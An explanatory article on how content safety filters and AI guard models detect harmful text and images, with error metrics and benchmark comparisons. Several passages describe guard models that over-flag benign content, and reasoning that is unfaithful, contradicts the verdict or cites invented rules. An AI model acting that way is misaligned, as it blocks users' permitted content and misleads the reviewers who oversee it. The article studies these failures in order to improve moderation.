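# Content safety filters for multimodal AI models: detecting harmful content, toxicity, bias and hallucination

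## What is a content safety filter, and how are its mistakes counted?

A content safety filter is an automatic system that labels text, images, audio or video as allowed or not allowed under a set of written rules, then triggers an action such as blocking the item, hiding it behind a warning or sending it to a human reviewer. Companies that run AI models apply filters to what users send and what the models produce. Social media platforms apply much the same technology to posts.

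A filter's written rules are its policy, and the policy's list of harm categories is its taxonomy. OpenAI's free moderation service is a simple example. According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service accepts text and images and covers thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. It returns an overall verdict, plus a yes or no and a numerical score for each category. Seven of the thirteen categories, including all those for hate and harassment, apply only to text, so a photograph of a hate symbol gets no hate score.

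Many newer filters are guard models, which are language models or multimodal models trained to check another model's inputs and outputs. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for text, images, video and audio. It takes the content and the policy guidelines, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the categories violated and a written explanation.

### Where a filter can act

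Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a friend to an assistant that can edit images and asks it to add a bleeding head wound for a horror-film poster. Filters can act on this request at several points, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes all of them in one product.

Developers first apply filters to the training data, long before a user types anything. OpenAI uses safety classifiers at this stage to keep out explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors. If the filter wrongly discards a medical photograph, the model learns a little less about wounds, but no user sees an error message, so nobody notices the mistake.

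Before any image generation begins, a language model checks the text of the request against the policy. The text mentions only a head wound and a film poster. A multimodal model then examines the uploaded photograph along with the text. The friend's age now matters, because a wound that would be acceptable on an adult actor may break the rules on a child. If the request passes, the image model draws the picture, and the same multimodal model checks it before the user gets it, because an innocent request can produce a picture that violates the policy.

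Review can continue after a response is delivered. For example, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for this stage that scores logged conversations so that reviewers know where to look first. Late review cannot stop a harmful image from reaching the user, but it can draw on a whole conversation or on many conversations.

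The assistant itself may also decline the request, or draw a less graphic wound than the user wanted. This behaviour comes from the model's training rather than from a filter, though it affects what reaches the filters.

### Four things to detect

Harmful content includes depictions of violence, sexual material, hate symbols and instructions for crimes. Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or abusive language. A filter needs a policy for judging both, because what is acceptable depends on the setting. A crude joke, for example, may be fine on a forum for adults but unacceptable in an app for children.

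A hallucination is a statement by a model that is unsupported by its input or by the facts. For example, a model might mention a dog when describing a photograph of an empty beach. The statement is false but polite and harmless, so a list of forbidden content would not catch it. The checker has to compare the statement with evidence, in this case the photograph.

Output bias, meaning stereotyped or unequal treatment of groups in what a model produces, is harder to identify from a single output. An ordinary policy check can flag some cases, such as a sentence that calls an ethnic group lazy. But if a user asks an image generator for a surgeon and it draws a man, nothing is wrong with that picture. If it draws men in 990 of 1,000 attempts, there is a pattern, which a filter that examines pictures one by one can't detect.

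The error counts below therefore work best for harmful content and toxicity, and they also work for hallucination when evidence is available. They all assume that each item has a correct label, but human labellers often disagree about what that label should be.

### Scores and the four possible outcomes

Most filters give each item a score, often between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the filter chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every item whose score reaches it. Iris Content Guard gives each item fourteen scores, one per harm category, and by default flags the item if any score is 0.5 or more.

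A score of 0.9 often does not mean a 90% chance that the item is disallowed. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found that all of them were overconfident, meaning their stated confidence was higher than the share of decisions they got right. Rescaling the scores with a single number per model cut this mismatch by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models, relies on yes-or-no verdicts because some commercial filters do not give customers scores. It lists Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail among them.

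Once the filter has decided, there are four possibilities.

| | Filter flags the item | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Item is disallowed | True positive (correct flag) | False negative (miss) |
| Item is acceptable | False positive (false alarm) | True negative (correct pass) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = true positives ÷ all disallowed items. In a test that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports, the image check caught 598 of 685 violating pictures, a recall of 87.3%; with the check on prompts added, the total rose to 658.
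- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all acceptable items.
- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged items.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A filter with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of about 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

Recall uses only the table's row of disallowed items, and the false positive rate uses only the row of acceptable ones. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the proportion of disallowed items, and so does F1, which is calculated partly from precision. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse measure when disallowed content is rare. If one item in a thousand is disallowed, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

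### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Ovalle and colleagues measured this trade-off on 3,195 test requests, of which 1,479 were harmful and 1,716 safe. With the threshold set so that Iris Content Guard flagged at most 5% of the safe requests, it caught 1,162 harmful ones (78.6%) and missed 317. At a limit of 10%, it caught 1,310 (88.6%) and missed 169. Moving from the 5% limit to the 10% limit therefore caught 148 more harmful requests and added about 86 false alarms.

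Filters with similar F1 scores can perform very differently at a strict threshold. On the same requests, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5% and Iris Content Guard had 88.8%. Their recall was also close when at most 10% of safe requests could be flagged, but at a 5% limit DeepSeek's fell to 46.6%, compared with 78.6% for Iris. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to the way reasoning models' scores bunch up near 0 and 1. DeepSeek flagged 8.6% of safe requests by default, and getting below 5% meant raising the threshold into a dense cluster of very high scores, where real violations were mixed with false alarms. The team ran its own test and works for Reflection, which built Iris Content Guard, so the size of Iris's lead may not carry over to other data, but bunched scores are a problem for any filter that has them.

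Before anyone adjusts them, filters also differ in whether they tend to flag benign content or miss harmful content. Hu's test drew about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

To compare such profiles, Hu assigns each filter a cost:

cost = (1 − b) × false positive rate + b × w × miss rate

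Here b is the base rate, the share of all items that are disallowed before any filtering, and w is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger than OLMo-2-7B, flagged 19% of benign items and missed 9% of harmful ones. If 1% of items are harmful and w is 1, the weighted error is 0.10 for OLMo and 0.19 for Qwen, so OLMo does better even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. If 5% are harmful and w is 10, the weighted error is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. In the 1% case, a filter that flagged nothing would beat both, with a weighted error of 0.01. Equal weights make little sense when harm is rare, because an operator who bothers to run a filter must think a miss is considerably worse than a false alarm.

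An operator can make the choice less difficult by sending uncertain cases to people. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of its remaining items wrong because it was too often confident in wrong answers, and human review of the uncertain half would not have caught those errors.

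### Why rare content produces so many false alarms

A filter whose recall and false positive rate sound good can still flag mostly acceptable items. Suppose a service handles one million items, of which 0.1% are disallowed, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 disallowed items but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Reviewers would have 10,890 flagged items to check, and about 8% of them would be real violations.

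The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is:

precision = b × recall ÷ (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

This filter is ninety times as likely to flag a disallowed item as an acceptable one, so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by ninety. If the odds were 1 to 999 before the flag, they are 90 to 999 after it, and the item is still probably acceptable. The next table shows the same filter at different base rates.

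| Base rate | Correct flags per million items | False flags per million items | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 15% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 62% |
| 2.7% | 24,300 | 9,730 | 71% | 80% |
| 31% | 279,000 | 6,900 | 98% | 94% |

The 31% in the bottom row is the share of harmful items in OpenAI's moderation benchmark, a common test for text filters. Ovalle and colleagues count 522 among its 1,680 items. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the share as 39%, and the precision would still be about 98% at that rate. Other benchmarks are even less like ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues put the unsafe share at 43% in VLGuard, which pairs images with text, at 59% in GuardBench and at 78% in their own collection. Several of the tests they list contain only unsafe items, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

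In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. They then gave Bluesky's policy to four models that read images and text together. The models' precision on these posts was between 0.31 and 0.55. Bluesky had already labelled another 1,000 posts under its policy, and 83.7% of those were unsafe. The same models' precision on that set was 0.87 or 0.88.

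The base rate does not explain all of that gap, since recall was also higher on the labelled posts. The false positive rate, however, was worse on them. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.5, the best of the four models on random posts, wrongly flagged 15 of the 973 acceptable random posts (1.5%) and roughly two thirds of the acceptable posts that Bluesky had labelled. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 posts from verified organisations. A filter's false positive rate therefore depends on the content it is tested on, and rises when the acceptable items are borderline. Precision on the labelled posts looked excellent only because so few of them were acceptable. The random sample contained just 27 unsafe posts, so a single post shifts recall by almost four percentage points.

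The base rate also affects how many false alarms a looser threshold adds for each extra harmful request it catches. On Reflection's test, where 46% of requests were harmful, raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10% added few false alarms per extra catch. At the same rates, in a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, the looser setting catches 100 more harmful requests but adds almost 50,000 false alarms. The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the test deliberately includes harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

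Whether a precision of 8% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. It can greatly help a review team, which would have 10,890 items to read instead of a million, with 90% of the violations among them. If every flag triggered an automatic block, the filter would wrongly block eleven users for every correct block. This is why *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to publish how well their classifiers work. Organisations need the figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. The paper discusses a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI estimates that it flags 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).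 That would nearly double precision but barely change recall.

Benchmarks are poor at showing improvements of this sort. Cutting the example filter's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises its F1 only from 94% to 95% at a base rate of 31%. In traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, the same change raises precision from 8% to 47%, a figure that *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also derives for defences against fraud with synthetic media. The moderation benchmark also couldn't measure the difference reliably, because it has only 1,158 safe items, on which a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about one mistake. To tell that filter from one with twice the rate, a tester would need many thousands of acceptable items that resemble those the filter will process in use.

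## How does a filter judge written text?

The way a filter judges text affects how often it misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The simplest filters look for banned terms. Later ones were trained on comments that people had rated, and the newest take the operator's policy as input and apply it to each text.

### Word lists

A word list filter flags any text that contains a listed term. It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see which term triggered a flag.

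Filtering by a list of words can remove harmless text, because the same word can appear in harmful and harmless sentences. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. It includes "sex", so the filter can remove a page of contraception advice along with pornography. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives more examples of sentences that contain commonly listed words, including a harmless report that a man called a woman a "terrorist" when they first met.

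Lists also miss insults and stereotypes built entirely from ordinary words, as *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) points out. The same paper tested using a list to block words while a model is writing. In one setting, adding the list cut the rate of toxic output on difficult prompts from 94% to 50%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, from 5.7 to 14.2.

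Developers still use word lists. *EGS* (2026), a safety framework for language models in education, uses a list of 350 terms. Its developers ranked candidate terms by a risk score, kept the top 5% because that cut-off gave the best F1, and then had experts revise the result. Phrases such as "commit crimes" and "having sex" scored high, but pupils also use them in questions about law or health, so the developers removed such phrases or gave them less weight. This reduces false alarms but makes the list worse at catching harmful requests that use the same phrases.

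### Classifiers trained on rated comments

A classifier learns from examples. Raters label many comments as toxic or not, and training adjusts a neural network until its scores fit those labels as closely as possible. The network can then take account of how words combine and score sentences that no rater has read.

The best-known filter of this kind is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, plus scores for attributes such as insult and threat. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API was free, covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw also released training data, including about two million reader comments for a public competition.

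Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, people who run online forums discuss switching to general-purpose language models.

A trained classifier reproduces the judgments its raters were instructed to make. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the raters could label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or its expected effect alone. Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity drives people away at all, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there.

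Perspective scores a text without the conversation around it, so a joke between friends gets the same score as an identical message to a stranger. It reads only the first 501 characters. Because it judges the surface of an isolated text, its typical errors include flagging replies that quote hateful claims to oppose them and missing hate that depends on background knowledge. It also misjudges dialects and words that name a social group.

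Scores from Jigsaw's toxicity model are easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic and half not, unlike an ordinary comment section. It also retrained the model without giving users version numbers, so the same text could get a different score later. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. The same update changed the order of a published ranking of 37 language models.

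Some of Perspective's poor results come from using it for tasks it was not built for. In detecting political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgements was at most 33% at any threshold. It also performed poorly on hate speech in realistic conditions, but better than the models that academics had built.

Hartmann and colleagues are most worried about developers who used Perspective both to clean a language model's training data and to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly treats a harmless phrase as toxic, the cleaning step removes texts that contain the phrase, and the language model learns to avoid it. Perspective then gives the model a low toxicity score, so the error looks like an improvement in safety.

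### Guard models with a fixed taxonomy

Guard models can take a whole conversation as input, along with instructions for judging it. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes it as a language model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that outputs its verdict as text. Meta trained it on a specific list of harm categories.

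Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows the same pattern. Its input contains the task, the categories, the conversation and the required answer format. It outputs a severity level and a category. When it judges a model's response, it also indicates whether the response was a refusal. The nine categories include violence, personal information and copyright violation.

Qwen (2025) trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, some of which target the typical error of word lists. For instance, the training data paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. A second version of Qwen3Guard checks a response token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) while the assistant is still writing, so it can interrupt the response before the user has read all of it.

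When these models err, it is typically because they correctly apply the wrong policy. The Qwen team tried to reduce this problem by adding a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. To find such content, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair flagged more content than the other, and labelled items controversial when the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives the F1 scores of the largest version, which has eight billion parameters, on five sets of user prompts.

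| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |

Neither the strict nor the loose mode is better on every benchmark, because the people who labelled Aegis had a stricter idea of harm than those who labelled ToxicChat. Qwen's headline average of 90.0% over seven prompt benchmarks uses the higher-scoring mode for each. Using a single mode for all seven would give an average of 86.2% (strict) or 86.3% (loose), slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's 87.0%. These lower averages are a better guide for operators who can't test both modes on labelled examples of their own traffic and choose the better one.

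A fixed taxonomy also reflects its developer's priorities. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events and public figures. On Qwen's own Chinese prompts about these topics, the largest version had an F1 of 88.6%, compared with 19.8% for Llama Guard 3. Much of that gap is probably because the developers chose to flag different things. Operators can switch between strict and loose modes, but any other change to the rules generally requires retraining.

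### Models that read the operator's policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy as part of its input. The operator writes the policy and can change the rules by editing it. The model reasons about how the rules apply to the text before it labels the text.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an item as right only if the model's labels were correct under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models OpenAI built them from. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, a filter that labelled items correctly 86% of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five labels right on only 47%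 of items.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform a model that works from the policy alone. Policy-based models are attractive because an operator can start without those examples.

The detail in an operator's policy strongly affects what a filter flags. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only the names and short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and improved F1 by up to 25%. The full Bluesky policy is about 3,000 words long, and Meta's is about 26,000. An operator who supplies one sentence per category will therefore probably get more false alarms, presumably because the model has to infer the exceptions.

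The team also tried showing the models ten typical posts for each label instead of a written policy. Gemini 3.5 did almost as well this way, with an F1 of 59% on random posts compared with 60% using the policy, but it cost 2.7 times as much to run.

### Shieldstral step by step

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, also takes its rules from the operator, but it answers with a single token and no reasoning. It has three billion parameters and handles both text and images. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes an input with three parts:

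- The instruction sets the context and how strict to be, for example that the model should flag only clear violations.
- The query is one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"
- The document is the item to judge, which can be a user's message, a model's response, both together, or an image with or without text.

The model processes all this in one forward pass, meaning that the input goes through the network once. A language model normally ends such a pass with a number for every token that could come next. Shieldstral uses only the numbers for "yes" and "no", here called z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score:

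s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose a message has a z_yes of 1.2 and a z_no of −0.4. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so s = 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 0.67), or about 0.83. This is above the standard threshold of 0.5, so Shieldstral flags the message. The score depends only on the gap between z_yes and z_no, which is 1.6 here. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags any message whose z_yes is higher than its z_no. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.9, the gap would have to be about 2.2, and this message would pass.

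A model that had only learned to spot unpleasant content could answer "yes" to almost any question about it. To prevent this, Mistral trained Shieldstral on contrastive pairs, in which the same text appears with two different questions. One training text encourages somebody to set a house on fire while the people inside are asleep. The right answer is "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence, and "no" when it is about a sibling category (a neighbouring one in the taxonomy) that the text does not violate. Since the text is identical in both cases, the model has to use the question to get both answers right.

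Mistral made about 4.4 million examples like this by having a language model rewrite safe texts so that they violated one category but not its sibling. It added these to 45.2 million text examples from public datasets and 4.5 million examples with images. The generated examples greatly improved results on unfamiliar categories. Before any safety training, the underlying model never reported a violation. Training on the public data and images brought its F1 on a validation set to 61.1%, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 84.4%. With those pairs, recall rose from 46% to 95%, while precision fell from 91% to 76%. Mistral then blended the weights of several versions of the model, which raised precision to 92% but lowered recall to 86%.

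### How well does Shieldstral work?

Mistral itself compared Shieldstral with ten other models. On text benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9%, matching gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times larger and reasons before it answers. On three image benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next best model, OmniGuard by Zhu and colleagues, though LlavaGuard, a specialised image model, scored highest on the LlavaGuard benchmark.

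A further test measured how well the models followed unfamiliar policies. It covered 52 narrow categories, and each question came with matching texts and near misses from a sibling category. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b led with an F1 of 94.1%, against 91.3% for Shieldstral. Mistral built the test with different categories and language models from those used for the training data, which guards against simple memorisation. But it used much the same contrastive method to generate both, so Shieldstral had been trained on this type of problem.

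Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls the model's score calibrated, meaning it can be read as a probability. But the benchmark comparisons all use Shieldstral at a threshold of 0.5, so they give little evidence of how it would perform at a stricter one.

In an independent test, Majumdar and colleagues ran Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 on their 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which 27 were unsafe, and compared each filter with the general-purpose model it was built on.

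| Model | Policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Scout, its base model | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 44% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 13% |
| Mistral's base model | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 35% |

Llama Guard 4 improved when it was given Bluesky's policy, but it still performed much worse than its base model. Its training on a fixed taxonomy seems to have made it harder to steer. Shieldstral flagged about a third of all posts, including nearly every unsafe one.

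The excess of false alarms may be partly due to the number of questions, since the team asked Shieldstral ten yes-or-no questions about each post. If one "yes" is enough to flag a post and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 4% on each question becomes 34% over ten. Recall is uncertain with only 27 unsafe posts, but the excess of false alarms is too large to be chance.

The problem did not appear on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where Shieldstral and its base model both had an F1 of 91%. Neither guard model was built mainly for social media, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would perform in a chatbot.

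### Is it worth reasoning before the verdict?

A model that reasons before judging a text must run a forward pass for every token it writes. Writing 100 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 100 passes, while Shieldstral needs only one.

Na tested whether writing out reasoning before a verdict improves accuracy, using two versions of the same small Llama model trained on the same 127,465 examples. The version trained to write its reasoning first had an average F1 score of 81.35%, and the version trained to give only the verdict scored 81.42%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier about a third of that size that reads the text in a single pass and generates no text, and it reached 82.9%.

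In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) got a more mixed result. They compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning usually raised overall accuracy. They switched reasoning on or off when the models were in use, whereas Na trained a separate model to answer directly, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The Apple team found that reasoning hurt detection at strict thresholds. When a fine-tuned safety classifier could flag no more than 1% of safe texts, it caught 40.0% of unsafe ones without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The cause was the same bunching of scores that Ovalle and colleagues saw in DeepSeek, with reasoning pushing the models' scores close to certainty even when their answers were wrong. Instructing a reasoning model to flag text only at 90% certainty or higher recovered some of the loss, but direct answers still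 did better overall.

Reasoning may be more useful when the policy is complicated. Na expects it to help with rules that involve several steps, combine several conditions or require looking something up, which the usual benchmarks don't test much. The lead of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on unfamiliar policies is only weak evidence for this, because that model is also far larger than Shieldstral and received a fuller policy for each category.

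Operators can also combine a fast filter with a reasoning model. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its internal reasoning model to examine, and sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background so that users do not have to wait. If the fast filter takes one pass per item and forwards 2% of a million items, and each chain of reasoning takes 100 passes, the total is about three million passes instead of 100 million. However, the reasoning model can only remove the fast filter's false alarms. It cannot catch violations that the filter misses, because the filter never forwards them.

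### Does a stated reason show why the filter decided?

If a filter gives a written reason for its decision, a reviewer can check it and an affected user can dispute it. The reason explains the decision only if it is faithful, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines as accurately reflecting the process that produced the answer. Even a sensible and correct reason may not reflect that process.

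Na found signs that guard models often settle on a verdict before reasoning. When a reasoning guard model reasoned through the same inputs again, the majority verdict changed in only 5.08% of cases. Na also trained a simple probe to read the verdict from the model's internal activity. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

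Stable verdicts do not prove that the written reasoning is irrelevant to the verdict, because several sound lines of reasoning should all lead to the same verdict on an easy case. The probe is better evidence because it suggests that the answer was available before the model wrote its reasons.

But the reasoning sometimes does affect the verdict. Chegini and colleagues stopped models after each token of reasoning and measured how likely they were to answer "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability climbed from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. It also rose steadily on average across many false alarms. The team picked these cases because they ended in false alarms, so the results do not show how often this happens. In such cases, though, the reasoning seems to have led the model to its mistake, and a reviewer who read it would learn something true about the decision.

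A filter's reason and verdict sometimes do not match. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found guard models that labelled a text safe after their reasoning identified a danger, as well as models that labelled a text unsafe after their reasoning supported allowing it. The team reduced both errors by training on examples in which the reason applies the policy correctly and the verdict follows from it. This makes the output more coherent, but not necessarily more faithful, because the model that wrote the training examples was given the correct verdict and produced reasons to justify it.

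OpenAI also warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that is not in the policy it was asked to apply. A platform that forwarded this reasoning to a user could cite a rule that does not exist. *LPG* (2026) presents a guard model whose verdict must include the number of each rule it flags as violated. A person can then look up the rule and judge whether it fits, although the number alone does not prove that the rule caused the decision.

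A more direct way to check whether a filter follows its policy is to change the policy and see whether the verdict changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images by testing models on the same picture under different policies. Existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the changed policies. Even if such a model's explanation for blocking a picture cites the current policy, the model might well have blocked the same picture under a policy that allowed it.

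## How are violence, sexual content and hate symbols found in images?

An image filter has to recognise what a picture shows and then decide whether the rules allow it in that setting. Operators use four main techniques: matching against known images, encoders that turn a picture into numbers, detectors for objects and written words, and guard models that answer questions about a picture. All four help with recognition, but only guard models attempt much of the decision.

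### Matching against known images

Hash matching looks for copies of pictures that somebody has already judged. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Image filters therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. A simple version works like this:

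1. Shrink the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and remove the colour.
2. Write a 1 for each pixel that is brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits.
3. Compare these digits with every fingerprint in a bank of banned pictures, and count the positions that differ.
4. Flag the picture if any count is at or below a threshold, such as five.

In hash matching, the fingerprint of a resized copy might differ from the original's in two positions, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 32. The method is fast, and the operator needs to store only the fingerprints, which matters for images of child sexual abuse because they are illegal to possess. But hash matching can't find a picture that nobody has added to the bank, such as a new photograph or a freshly generated image.

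A mistake in the bank affects every copy of the picture. Meta's bank, the Media Matching Service, once contained a political cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man with batons, so the system automatically flagged the cartoon for removal whenever users posted it. The Verge reported that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. The mistake was adding the cartoon to the bank. The software matched it correctly, so a stricter threshold would not have helped.

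### Turning a picture into a vector

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar vectors even if none of their pixels match, so a filter built on an encoder can classify new images. Many filters use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture's vector points in a similar direction to the vector of a caption that fits it.

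To get a verdict from a vector, a developer can train a small classifier on labelled pictures. The simplest kind learns a weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

Here v is the image's vector, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w · v means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Suppose the vector had only three numbers, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, with weights of 2, −1 and 1.5 and a constant of −1.4. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.1 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 1.0, and the score would be about 0.73.

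The other option is to compare the picture with written descriptions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

similarity = (v · t) ÷ (length of v × length of t)

Here t is the vector of a description such as "a photo of a street fight". This method needs no labelled pictures, and the operator can add a category by writing a new description. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used filter, Q16, that combines the two approaches. Q16 compares each picture with two vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. These vectors serve as descriptions, but training sets their values.

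Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, used description matching to search 238 million images for material to train a guard model. They wrote more than 8,480 descriptions of risky scenes and kept a picture only if its similarity to the closest description was above 0.3. They treated pictures with a similarity above 0.95 to each other as near-duplicates, a check similar in purpose to perceptual hashing. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, then judged whether each remaining picture was safe. This step was needed because a match shows only a picture's topic. For example, a description of fake passports would also match a police leaflet on how to spot them.

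A single vector has to summarise the whole picture, so a small detail such as a badge on a lapel may hardly affect it.

### Finding objects and reading words

An object detector searches a picture for specific things and returns a box around each one, with a label and a score. It can find a small symbol in the corner of a photograph it has never seen, but only if it was trained on that symbol.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, built a hate symbol detector called HateVision. According to ADL's *Steam-Powered Hate*, its staff trained the detector on 65,954 examples of 39 symbols. On test images it found 78.7% of the symbols, and 97.1% of its detections were correct. ADL deliberately favoured precision over recall.

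Text recognition software transcribes writing in an image, and a text filter then judges the transcript. This method works on slogans it hasn't encountered before, provided they are legible. Like a word list, however, it ignores the setting, so a racist slogan on a banner and the same slogan in a museum display produce identical text. Weapon detectors have a similar weakness, since they apply the label "knife" whether the knife appears in a cooking lesson or a threat.

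### Asking a question about the picture

A vision-language guard model takes an image together with a written policy or question. Its image encoder typically produces many vectors for different parts of the image instead of one for the whole. A language model processes these vectors along with the text and answers, for example with "yes" or "no", as Shieldstral does. Such a guard model can judge new images and consider how things in them relate, such as a line drawn through a symbol.

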